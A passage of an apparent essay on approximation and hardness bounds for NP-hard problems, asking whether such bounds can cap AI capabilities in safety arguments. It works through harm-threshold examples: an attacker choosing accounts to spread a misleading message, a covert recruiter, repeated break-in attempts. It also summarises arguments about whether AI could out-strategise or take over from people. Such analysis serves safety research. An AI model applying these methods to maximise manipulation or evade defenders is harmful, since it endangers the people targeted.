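The best guarantees for these problems mostly come from comparing the algorithm's solution with a relaxed solution, as in the Goemans-Williamson algorithm. This method can't prove a guarantee better than the integrality gap, which for a minimization problem is the largest ratio, over all instances, of the true optimum to the relaxed optimum.

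For example, a valley could have three cities at each end, forming a triangle with sides of 1 km. Three separate 100 km roads run through the valley, each joining a city in one triangle to a city in the other. Each road has a city at every kilometre, which makes 303 cities in all. Distances are measured by road.

The relaxed solution gives the value 1 to every link along the three roads and ½ to each of the six triangle links. The values at each city add up to 2, as the rules require, and the total length is 303 km. A real tour has to cross the valley an even number of times, so it can't use each of the three roads just once. The shortest tour goes up one road, comes back down another, and covers nearly all of the third road twice, for a total of 402 km, or 1.327 times the relaxed length. With longer roads, the ratio approaches 4/3.

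On this map, even the best tour is 1.327 times the relaxed length, so no one can prove that an algorithm's tours are always less than 1.327 times the relaxed length. Longer roads raise this limit to 4/3. *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant* puts the integrality gap between 4/3 and just under 3/2, and the long-standing conjecture is that it is exactly 4/3. A proof of the conjecture would give a fast way to estimate the length of the best tour within a factor of 4/3, but not necessarily a way to find a tour within that factor. Gupta and colleagues report that the conjecture is open even for graphic distances, although computers have confirmed it for all instances with up to ten cities.

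A particular algorithm can also do worse than its relaxation allows. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) discusses instances where the random-tree method does no better than 11/8. Even a perfect analysis of that method could therefore lower the guarantee in our example from 1,500 km to no less than 1,375 km. The same researchers already have a different algorithm that achieves 4/3 on the class of instances they consider.

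*Asymmetric TSP* (2026) reports that the integrality gap for the asymmetric traveling salesman problem is at least 2, so proofs based on the usual relaxation can't establish an approximation ratio below 2. For the Steiner tree problem, *The Bidirected Cut Relaxation for Steiner Tree* (2026) builds networks to study the limits of "moat growing", a method that expands regions around the points to be connected until the regions meet.

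An integrality gap limits only one way of proving guarantees, not every algorithm. Raghavendra's theorem turns integrality gaps into NP-hardness bounds for constraint satisfaction problems, as with the ring of five nodes, but nobody has proved anything similar for the travelling salesman problem. The valley isn't a hard instance, since its best tour is easy to find. An AI system using another method could beat 4/3 without contradicting any known result.

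### Reductions lose constants

Lower bounds such as 111/110 are close to 1 because of how researchers prove them. Most of the proofs start from Håstad's equations, for which it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all can hold at once or only about half. The reduction to Max-3SAT needs only four clauses per equation, so it preserves much of that difference.

Tours are much harder to connect to equations. Liu and colleagues describe the reduction for the case where every distance between cities is 1 or 2, so a tour of N cities has length N plus the number of links of length 2. The reduction represents each equation by a small group of cities, called a gadget, arranged so that each unsatisfied equation adds one link of length 2 to the tour.

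A variable appears in many equations, and each appearance needs its own copy. If the copies could take different values, every equation could be satisfied separately and the two cases would no longer differ. The reduction therefore adds constraints requiring pairs of copies to be equal, arranged so that if a minority of the copies differs from the rest, at least as many of these constraints fail as there are copies in the minority. Changing the minority to match the others then never increases the total number of broken constraints.

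This checking takes a lot of cities. It needs about 6.9 variables for each copy, or about 21 for each equation, and all of these need cities of their own. The final instance has about 263 cities per original equation. When half the equations fail, the tour gains half a unit of length per equation, on top of a length of about 263. The ratio is

1 + 0.5/263.4 = 1 + 5/2634 ≈ 1.0019.

The difference shrinks from one half to less than 0.2% because most of the cities are there only to keep the copies consistent.

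Improving the bound therefore largely means making these constructions smaller. Chlebík and Chlebíková showed that slightly better networks for linking the copies would move the metric bound from 123/122 to 117/116, and Nagda and colleagues reached 111/110 with a gadget found by an AI search. The bounds for asymmetric tours and Steiner trees come from the same kind of chain. In *Towards Better Inapproximability Bounds for TSP*, Karpinski describes the challenge as "global dependencies". Whether a set of links forms a single tour depends on all the links at once, while checking a clause involves only three variables.

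A lower bound of 1.009 is weak evidence that ratios such as 1.05 are achievable, because the bound mostly reflects how many cities the best known reduction uses.

### Colouring networks that need only three colours

A colouring of a network gives each node a colour so that linked nodes always differ. In exam scheduling, for example, the nodes are exams, links join exams that share a student, and colours are time slots. If we know that three colours are enough for a network, but not how to assign them, how many colours does a fast algorithm need?

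In 1983, Wigderson found a simple method for colouring networks that can be coloured with three colours. A node's neighbours can't share its colour, so two colours are enough for them, and a two-colouring is easy to find by following links. In a network of 10,000 nodes, as long as some node has at least 100 uncoloured neighbours, the method colours all of those neighbours with two new colours. This can happen at most 100 times, so it uses at most 200 colours. After that, every node has fewer than 100 uncoloured neighbours, so 100 more colours are enough for the rest. The total is at most 300 colours, or 3√n for a network of n nodes.

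Later algorithms lowered the exponent from 0.5 to 0.25 and then, in much smaller steps, to just under 0.2. According to *Color a 3-colorable graph with fewer than O(n^0.19539) colors* (2026), Bansal, Huang and Lee set the current record of n^0.19539 colours in February 2026. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 15 colours for a million nodes and 57 for a billion.

At that time, colouring a 3-colourable network was known to be NP-hard only with up to five colours, far fewer than the best algorithms used. In September 2026, Yumou Fei, Dor Minzer and Shuo Wang proved in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that it is NP-hard with any fixed number of colours, however large.

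Their main result concerns games similar to the unique games in the previous section. In a 4-to-1 game, the labels at one end of each link fall into groups of four, and each group matches a single label at the other end. With eight labels on the left, for example, labels 1 to 4 might match A and labels 5 to 8 might match B. The theorem says that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard, with some number of labels, to distinguish games where all the constraints can hold at once from games where at most a fraction ε can.

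Fully satisfiable unique games can be solved easily by following the constraints from one label to the next. That method fails here because each step from right to left leaves four possibilities, so the choices multiply.

Perfect completeness, the property that all the constraints can hold at once, is essential for colouring. If a few constraints had to fail, the reduction would produce networks where a few nodes can't be properly coloured, so the networks wouldn't be 3-colourable. A 2023 result already showed hardness for networks in which three colours work for nearly all the nodes. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't settle the colouring problem by itself, because its games are only nearly satisfiable.

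Perfect completeness also determined the proof's starting point. Earlier work on such games started from Håstad's linear equations, but when all of those can hold together, Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Fei, Minzer and Wang started from quadratic equations, which contain products of two variables and remain NP-hard to solve even when all of them can hold. They then added an intermediate stage that turns the quadratic equations into linear ones and checks that the values claimed for the products form a low-rank table, as real products would. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists OpenAI's own papers on the hardness of this colouring problem and on the stronger 2-to-1 version of the theorem, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's argument.

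The same theorem implies a hardness result for matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a table, which recommendation systems use to predict ratings. Suppose at least 90% of the entries are known and some completion has rank 3, which roughly means that three underlying factors explain the whole table. Then finding a completion of rank k with entries of limited size is NP-hard for every fixed k above 3.

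Even after this advance, the gap for colouring is very wide. The lower bound excludes every fixed number of colours, but the algorithms use a number that grows as a power of n, and everything between is open. An algorithm that used log n colours, about 20 for a million nodes, would not contradict any known result. Under a stronger assumption, the lower bound also excludes a number of colours that grows with n, but only as slowly as a logarithm taken perhaps ten times in a row, when taking the base-2 logarithm five times already reduces 2^65536 to 1.

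The theorem also doesn't give a network size at which a fast algorithm would need more than a given number of colours. It rules out a fast algorithm that colours every 3-colourable network with 15 colours, but not one that works on every such network with up to a million nodes.

### Treewidth and sparsest cut

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To define it, we cover the network with overlapping groups of nodes, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. The two ends of every link must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given node must be connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. Given an arrangement of width w, we can solve many NP-hard problems on a network of n nodes in only about 2^w × n steps.

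In 2005 Feige, Hajiaghayi and Lee gave a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of about √log OPT, where OPT is the treewidth. No polynomial-time algorithm with a constant ratio is known. The NP-hardness result, from 2024, rules out only a ratio of 1.00005. For a network of treewidth 1,000, that ratio allows an error of 0.05, and because widths are whole numbers, the result rules out only finding the exact answer. It rules out an error of one only when the treewidth reaches 20,000.

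If the stronger version of the Unique Games Conjecture that also gives a bound for densest k-subgraph is true, no fast algorithm achieves any fixed ratio for treewidth. That version is still unproved, so a cautious safety argument can use only the bound of 1.00005.

Algorithms allowed more than polynomial time can also achieve better ratios. In 2021 Korhonen found one with a ratio of 2 whose running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with n. It may be practical for a huge network of treewidth 10, in which case the polynomial-time gap matters little.

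The treewidth algorithm repeatedly splits the network at a bottleneck, using a relaxation like the one for sparsest cut. Sparsest cut is the problem of dividing a network into two parts while cutting few links per pair of nodes separated. The general version gives some pairs more weight than others. Arora, Rao and Vazirani achieved a ratio of about √log n for equal weights in 2004, and the ratio for the general version is larger by a factor of log log n. In 2005 researchers showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm achieves a fixed ratio for the general version. The same result is now known assuming only P ≠ NP. Naor and Young showed that the standard relaxation for the general version has an integrality gap of about √log n, so substantially better algorithms would need a different relaxation.

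OpenAI's collection includes a paper on hardness and relaxation gaps for sparsest cut with equal weights, and another on representing distances in planar networks, which can be drawn without links crossing. By a known equivalence, the second paper's result implies that a simpler relaxation has a constant integrality gap on planar networks. A lower bound for sparsest cut in general networks therefore can't be used to argue for a limit on AI performance in tasks where the networks are planar, as many road maps are.

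### k-median, bin packing and superstring

The k-median problem is to choose k warehouse locations that minimize the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse. *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) achieves a ratio arbitrarily close to 2, and the lower bound is about 1.74. This gap may already be closed, because OpenAI's collection has an entry called "The metric k-median approximation threshold and recovery".

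An approximation ratio can be misleading for bin packing, the task of packing items into as few equal-sized bins as possible. Deciding whether two bins are enough is NP-hard, and an algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 would have to use two whenever two suffice. So no fast algorithm has a ratio below 3/2 on all instances, unless P = NP. But this hardness comes from instances where the question is whether two bins are enough. When the best packing uses 1,000 bins, a method from the 1970s needs at most 1,222. It places the largest items first and puts each in the first bin with room. Hoberg and Rothvoss later found an algorithm that uses at most OPT plus a multiple of log OPT bins, so its percentage error shrinks towards zero as the number of bins grows. It would therefore be badly wrong to conclude from the 3/2 bound that a fast algorithm must use at least 50% more bins than necessary for a large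 warehouse.

The classical hardness results don't rule out an algorithm that always uses at most OPT + 1 bins. Researchers had conjectured that the value of the usual relaxation, the configuration LP, is never more than one bin below the optimum once rounded up. OpenAI's collection lists a result on "unbounded configuration-LP gaps", which suggests that the conjecture is false. If the gap between the relaxation and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, no proof that compares a packing with this relaxation can establish an OPT + 1 guarantee.

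The superstring problem is to find the shortest string that contains every string in a given list. It is a simple model of assembling DNA from fragments. A natural greedy method repeatedly merges the two strings with the largest overlap. For example, given the strings c(ab)¹⁰, (ba)¹⁰ and (ab)¹⁰c, where the exponent means ten repetitions, the greedy method merges the first and third, which overlap in 20 letters. It then has to append the second in full, giving 42 letters. The best answer, c(ab)¹¹c, has 24. With more repetitions, the ratio of these lengths approaches 2.

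*A Tight Cycle-Cover Inequality for Shortest Common Superstring* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proved in August that the greedy method never exceeds a ratio of 3 and that another algorithm achieves 7/3, down from 2.466. Less than two months later, OpenAI's collection listed an algorithm with a ratio of 2. The lower bound is still 333/332. *Improved Approximation Algorithms and Hardness Results for Shortest Common Superstring* (Yamano and Shibuya, 2026) extended that bound to the version in which a fragment may come from either strand of the DNA.

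### Comparing the widths of gaps

Some of these gaps are between two constants, some grow with the logarithm of the input size n, and some grow with a power of n. Complexity theorists usually consider a power of n far worse than a logarithm, and a logarithm worse than a constant. That ordering is correct for sufficiently large inputs, but it can be wrong at the sizes people use in practice.

| n | √log₂ n | log₂ n | n^0.195 |
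|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 3.2 | 10 | 3.9 |
| One million | 4.5 | 20 | 15 |
| One billion | 5.5 | 30 | 57 |
| One trillion | 6.3 | 40 | 221 |

For a million nodes, 15 colours is five times the three needed. The guarantee for asymmetric tours is 12.26 times the optimum, but that gap counts as the smaller kind because the factor doesn't grow with the number of nodes. Ignoring hidden constants, the colouring guarantee becomes the worse of the two only at about 100 million nodes. Those constants can change which guarantee is worse at a given size, and papers that state a guarantee as "about √log n" often don't calculate them.

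The same ratio also has different consequences in different problems. A tour twice as long as necessary uses twice as much fuel. But if an algorithm finds an arrangement of width 40 for a network of treewidth 20, a method that takes 2^w × n steps on an arrangement of width w needs about a million times as many steps as it would with the best arrangement.

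## Comparing the ceiling with the level that would do harm

Harm may begin at a much lower solution quality than a hardness bound rules out. Someone who wants to mislead 200,000 people doesn't need the campaign that would mislead the most people. To judge whether a bound offers any protection, we have to find the harm threshold, which is the solution quality at which the task becomes dangerous. We then check whether known algorithms can reach that threshold, the bound rules it out, or it falls in the gap between the two.

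- **Achieved range:** the bound offers no protection.
- **Open range:** nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can guarantee the harmful quality, and an AI system might find one next month.
- **Excluded range:** the bound is a candidate for a capability ceiling. It is only a candidate because the instances an attacker faces may be easier than the worst ones.

### Choosing the accounts that spread a message furthest

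Influence maximization is the problem of choosing the k accounts on a social network from which a message will spread furthest. In its standard version, the independent cascade model, each account that gets the message has one chance to pass it to each contact and succeeds with a known probability. The reach of a set of accounts is the average number of people who end up with the message when it starts from that set.

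*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015) analyses a greedy method that chooses k accounts, each time adding the one that increases the reach most. Reach has diminishing returns, because a new account's audience may already have the message from earlier ones. As in the argument for set cover, each choice closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current reach and the best reach. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e. The greedy method therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the best reach, about 63.2%.

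Computing a set's reach exactly is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, but sampling gives good estimates. A program picks a random account and traces links backwards from it, keeping each link with its own probability. It records every account from which the message would have arrived. An account that appears in 3% of these samples reaches about 3% of the network on average. Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, showed how to get arbitrarily close to the 63.2% guarantee in time nearly proportional to the network's size. In parallel work, Zhang obtained the same result through interactions with GPT-6 Astra. Both made the method faster without changing the 63.2% guarantee.

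Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for networks with one-way links. Kempe and colleagues proved this by a reduction from maximum coverage, the task of choosing k sets that together contain as many items as possible. They create one account for each set and many accounts for each item, with links that always pass the message on. Choosing the best accounts then amounts to choosing the best sets, and Feige had proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for that task unless P = NP.

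Now suppose the best k accounts would reach one million people.

| Harm threshold | Share of the best reach | Range | Protection from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people | 20% | Achieved | None |
| 500,000 people | 50% | Achieved | None |
| 700,000 people | 70% | Excluded | Candidate ceiling |

The harm threshold is 700,000 people, but the bound is a share of the best possible reach, so whether it rules out that number depends on how large the best reach is. If the best reach were two million, the threshold would be 35% of it, which the greedy method guarantees. If it were 600,000, nobody could reach 700,000, however much computing they used. The threshold is in the excluded range only when the best reach is between 700,000 and about 1,107,000.

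An analyst usually can't compute the best reach, but can bound it by running the greedy method. If the method reaches 632,000 people, the best reach is between 632,000 and one million. If it reaches 700,000, an attacker can reach that many too, whatever the theorem implies about other networks.

### When the model or the rules change

The conclusion about 700,000 also depends on how messages are assumed to spread. If links work equally well in both directions, the greedy method guarantees slightly more than 63.2%. According to *Limitations of Greed* (2020), the hardness result for such networks rules out only guarantees above 1 − τ, for some constant τ greater than 0. In the linear threshold model, an account shares the message once enough of its contacts have, with a random threshold for each account. The greedy method guarantees 63.2% in this model. *Algorithms and Complexity of Influence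 Maximization on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) proves a limit of the same form, 1 − τ, even for networks without cycles. The proofs establish only that some τ exists. If it is small, as seems likely, 70% is neither guaranteed by the greedy method nor ruled out by the proofs in either case.

If the thresholds are fixed instead of random, returns no longer diminish. The first few contacts may have no effect and the next may push the account past its threshold, so checking only one step ahead shows no progress. Kempe and colleagues proved that in this case no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny share of the best reach on large networks.

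| How the message spreads | 200,000 or 500,000 people | 700,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, one-way links | Achieved | Excluded |
| Independent cascade, two-way links | Achieved | Probably open |
| Linear threshold, random thresholds | Achieved | Probably open |
| Fixed thresholds | Excluded | Excluded |

Someone writing a safety case could reach almost any conclusion from this table by choosing the model, so the choice needs evidence about how people pass messages on.

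An attacker may also be able to add accounts. According to *Submodular Secretary Problems* (2016), k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − e^(−k/k′) of what the best k′ accounts would reach. For 70%, k/k′ must be ln(1/0.3), or about 1.204. If the best 100 accounts would reach one million people, the greedy method guarantees 700,000 with 121 accounts and 900,000 with 231. Feldman and Kuhnle (2025), in *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization*, show that this trade-off is essentially the best possible for problems with diminishing returns in general. The candidate ceiling on 700,000 therefore holds only if the attacker can't get 21 more accounts. Making fake accounts expensive may protect a platform more than the theorem does.

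The "best reach" assumes that the attacker chooses all the accounts in advance. An attacker who posts from one account, watches how far the message spreads and then picks the next can do better. *Adaptivity Gaps for Influence Maximization* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) reports that on some networks with one-way links, the best such strategy reaches about 2.618 times as many people as the best fixed set. It also reports that a greedy adaptive strategy reaches at least 63% as many people as the best adaptive one. So if the best fixed set on one of these networks reaches one million people, the greedy strategy could reach about 1.65 million. This doesn't contradict the hardness bound, which compares algorithms only with fixed sets.

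Sometimes the attacker can skip the optimization. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) studied random networks in the independent cascade model. They found that either choosing slightly more accounts at random reaches more people than the optimal choice, or even the optimal choice doesn't spread the message far. Their 2018 working paper illustrates this with a star network, in which one central account has a huge number of contacts with no other links, and each link passes the message on half the time. Starting from the centre reaches half the network. Six accounts chosen at random will almost certainly miss the centre, but at least one of them passes the message to it with probability 1 − 1/64, so they reach about 98% as many people. In the working paper, they also warn that random choice does badly when people need to hear a message from several contacts before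 acting on it.

### The same goal written two ways

The verdict can differ even when the task stays the same. Suppose the organiser of a covert group wants to recruit people who don't know each other from a network of 1,000, so that a member who is caught can't name another. Such a group is an independent set, and the people left out form a vertex cover. If the smallest cover has 490 people, the largest group has 510.

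A fast algorithm with a ratio of 2 for vertex cover may return a cover of 980 people when the smallest has 490. That leaves a group of 20 when 510 was possible, so a cover twice the minimum size leaves a group 25.5 times smaller than the maximum.

Suppose a group of 20 is enough to do harm. If we treat the task as finding a large independent set, 20 is about 4% of the optimum. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum on all networks, so the harm threshold appears to be in the excluded range. But on every network of 1,000 people with a cover of 490 or fewer, the vertex cover algorithm guarantees a group of at least 20, so for these networks the threshold is in the achieved range.

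The second verdict is correct for this network. The lower bound for independent set applies to algorithms that must work on all networks, including ones where the largest group is a small fraction of the nodes, while the cover algorithm's guarantee relies on more than half the people being able to join. If only half can join, as in the earlier example with a smallest cover of 500, the cover algorithm doesn't guarantee any recruits. Anyone making a safety argument should therefore state the goal in the units that measure the harm, such as the number of recruits, and then look for algorithms for every equivalent form of the problem.

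### Comparing an AI system with people

So far, the harm threshold has been a fixed level of quality. In a contest, an AI system only has to do better than its opponents, and the optimum may be far beyond all of them. *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (2018) describes a test on a network of 10,748 nodes in which the greedy method reached 18% more nodes than choosing the best-connected ones, and 40% more than choosing the most central ones. If two campaigns compete for attention and one has an 18% advantage, it hardly matters that neither can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum.

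Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* develops this objection in detail. It breaks the argument for a ceiling into a chain of premises. Most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, and these have small long-term consequences. Gwern thinks each premise is false or doubtful, and that the argument fails if any of them does.

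One of Gwern's objections is that complexity theory ignores constant factors such as a computer's speed, so two agents can face the same growth in running time while one is a thousand times faster. An AI system may also obtain far more hardware than any person could use. How much this helps depends on the task. With a million times as much computing power, an algorithm that takes n² steps can handle inputs 1,000 times as long, but an exhaustive search that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about 20 more variables. So the objection is weak for tasks that really need exponential time, and for them the premise that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems is about right.

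The objection about returns is stronger, because it applies even then. Gwern's main example is chess. In 2016, the program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat that score as the probability of winning a game, Komodo has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford puts the best programs now above 3600, which raises the expected score per game to more than 98%. None of these programs plays perfect chess, but to win they only have to make fewer mistakes than their opponents.

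Small advantages grow in the same way. Suppose an AI system wins each round of a 101-round match with probability 55%, independently of the other rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins the match. The system wins 55.55 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It needs 51 to win the match, which is about one standard deviation below the average, so it wins the match about 84% of the time.

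| Chance of winning a round | Match of 11 rounds | Match of 101 rounds | Match of 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

Advantages can also multiply. If a project has five stages and the system does 10% better at each, the final output is 61% higher.

These calculations assume that the rounds are independent and that the system can lose some of them and continue. If one common factor decides every round, 101 rounds are no better than one. If a single failure eliminates an attacker who succeeds with probability 55% each time, that attacker gets through ten rounds only about once in 400 attempts. Repetition therefore helps an attacker who can try again after a failed break-in, but hurts one who must stay hidden for years.

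### Does planning further ahead help?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that a large advantage in intelligence would bring little benefit in long-range strategy. In their view, companies and countries are chaotic in roughly the way the weather is. Sophisticated methods predict better than simple ones over short periods, but beyond some horizon no method beats a rule of thumb.

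In a simple model where the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise give only about ten more days of useful prediction, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Another factor of 1,000 gives another ten days, so even an enormous advantage in data and computing adds only a fixed number of days to the forecast.

Barak and Edelman also distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes a test, from AI that pursues its own plans over years. They think long-term AI should be compared with people who have the help of short-term AI, rather than with people alone, as is usual. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage. As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives of large firms scored 0.85 standard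 deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2. If processing information were the key to running a company, they argue, companies would choose leaders with much higher scores.

The Swedish data seem weak evidence about AI, since they cover only the range of human scores and companies choose leaders for many other reasons. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), a study of Twitter, gives better support. Its best models explained less than half of the variation in how far messages spread, despite a huge amount of data on users and content, and it concludes that realistic limits on prediction are not much higher. But someone who sends thousands of messages doesn't need to predict how far each one will spread. Choosing better accounts raises the average, and over many messages much of the luck cancels out.

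The same reasoning limits the argument from chaos more generally. A system that can't predict more than ten days ahead can make a new plan every day and keep whatever it gains. If it has a small advantage in each short period, it can win a long contest without predicting the outcome. Chaos prevents this only if early gains have no bearing on who is ahead later, and money, stolen data and computer access usually don't disappear quickly enough for that.

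The point about opponents is harder to answer. If people with short-term AI reduce the system's chance of winning a round from 55% to 51%, its chance of winning the 101-round match falls from 84% to 58%. Whether they can do this depends on how much they leave to their tools. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner had nothing left to add. In that situation, people could keep up only by letting the program choose the moves.

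A reader's comment under the essay also objects that an AI system needs to find only one area where long-range strategy gives it a significant advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that there are none. They present their view as more likely true than false, but they have not proved it. Their view is also limited to long-term strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which has short-term goals and quick feedback, so their argument sets no ceiling there. Gwern's argument about repeated contests applies most directly to such tasks.

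### Defenders face hard problems too

Defenders need to solve hard problems too, which a safety argument may overlook if it counts hardness only as an obstacle for attackers. One such problem is verifying a neural network, which means checking whether any allowed input can push its output past a safe limit. For example, a self-driving car's developer might want to know whether some small change to an image of a stop sign could make the car's network misread it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex with proving that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

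The networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how to turn a 3-SAT formula into such a network, with four neurons for each clause. The network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. With 60 clauses, the maximum is 20 if the formula is satisfiable and 18 if at most 54 clauses can be satisfied. A verifier that could always tell whether the output can exceed 19 would distinguish these two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard by Håstad's theorem on Max-3SAT.

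Such networks don't need precisely chosen weights to be hard to verify. They remain hard when Soltanalian adds random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight, where the original weights are between −1 and 1, because for large formulas the noise almost never changes the correct answer. This result needs the slightly stronger assumption that covers randomized algorithms. The theorem still concerns networks that an adversary designed before the noise was added, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

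Making the network narrow doesn't help much either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that verification is NP-complete even when each layer has only four neurons and the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The proof stores a whole assignment in the number's base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131. The layers read the digits and check the clauses one after another. Approximating the network's lowest output to within a certain fixed error is also NP-hard, so accepting a slightly inaccurate answer doesn't always make the defender's problem easy.

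An attacker needs only one dangerous input and can confirm that it works by running the network once, while a defender must show that no such input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the defender's task is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that is easy to check. Here the question is whether every input is safe, and a dangerous input proves that the answer is "no". Most complexity theorists believe that some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

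A verifier that always gives an answer may need exponential time. A faster one replaces the network with a simpler approximation, and sometimes can't decide whether the network is safe. If it proves the network safe, the result is just as valid. If it can't decide, the developer has to change the network, restrict its inputs or accept the risk.

Defenders have one advantage because they can often choose the instance. Barak and Edelman suggest that people using short-term AI could build far more software with formal security proofs. NP-hardness makes it difficult to verify an arbitrary network after training, but a developer can still design a system and its proof together, and checking a finished proof is fast.

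## Comparing worst cases with the instances that occur

Worst-case lower bounds do not show how common the hard instances are, so a claimed ceiling on AI capabilities also needs evidence about the instances an AI system would meet. For some NP-hard problems, the instances that occur in practice are often much easier than the worst case.

### Tours of more than 80,000 stops

In March 2025 a team finished computing the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The tour takes 178 days and two hours to walk, and the number of possible tours has 367,309 digits. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, no one has solved a larger road-map instance to proven optimality. The university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a slightly larger instance from chip design, which the program Concorde solved in 2005–06.

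Checking tours one by one is hopeless at this size, so the team closed in on the optimum from above and below.

1. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH improves a tour by repeatedly swapping a few of its links for others that make it shorter. An hour after receiving the data, Helsgaun had a tour only 0.09% longer than the optimum. The next day he merged 47 tours into one that turned out to be optimal.
2. For a lower bound, Concorde starts from the subtour relaxation described earlier, which allows fractional links. It looks for a rule that every real tour obeys but the relaxed solution breaks, adds the rule and solves again. Each such rule is a cutting plane, and adding one can only raise the lower bound. In the valley with three roads, one useful rule follows from the fact that every tour crosses the valley an even number of times.
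3. When new rules stop helping much, the program switches to branch and bound. It might pick a link, for example, and separate the tours that use it from those that don't. It then adds cutting planes to each subproblem, splits again where necessary, and drops a subproblem once its lower bound rules out a tour better than the best one known.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the work with that required for four other large instances solved since 2016. Processor time is the total over all the cores the teams used.

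| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

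For the Korean map, the team spent much longer on each subproblem and tried 16 ways of splitting it before choosing one. They don't know whether this strategy is generally better or just happened to work better on this map.

The worst-case bound for metric distances rules out any guarantee of a tour shorter than 111/110 times the optimum, or 179.7 days on this map. Helsgaun's first tour took 178.2 days. This doesn't contradict the bound, since LKH has no guarantee and may do badly on other maps. But using the theorem to predict how short a tour software could find for these 81,998 bars would have given the wrong answer.

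LKH also seems to work well on much larger maps. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* reports that Helsgaun's best tour of about 1.9 million places around the world is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible.

Extra constraints can make far smaller instances difficult. In vehicle routing with time windows, several vehicles share the stops, and each stop accepts deliveries only at certain times. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026), a log of the best known solutions to standard test instances, lists five improvements dated 25 November 2026, including one for an instance with only 167 locations.

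### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas from chip and software verification that have far too many variables for exhaustive search. Their success does not come from the October algorithms for 3-SAT, which help only on inputs too large to store. The annual SAT Competition measures the solvers' progress. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organizers planned 300 to 600 test problems for 2026 and required main-track solvers to back each answer with a certificate that a separate program can check. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group that entered the competition, gives the winners' results.

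| Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Core-seconds available | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 | 301 |

With 32 times as much processor time, the largest system solved only 25 more formulas than the single-core winner. The gain is small partly because parallel solvers waste some of their processor time. The rest is what one would expect if the remaining formulas are much harder than the others.

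These results don't give a success rate for practical use, because the organisers choose the problems. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains that a related competition, on pseudo-Boolean problems, limited the number of easy instances in its main tracks this year because solvers had finished many of them very quickly in 2025. The constraints in these problems are inequalities between sums of true-or-false variables. According to CRIL, a leading solver finished 179 of the 208 instances in one category, half of those in about half a second or less, but failed to solve the other 29, so an average over the category would describe hardly any of its instances.

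### Approximation schemes for points in the plane

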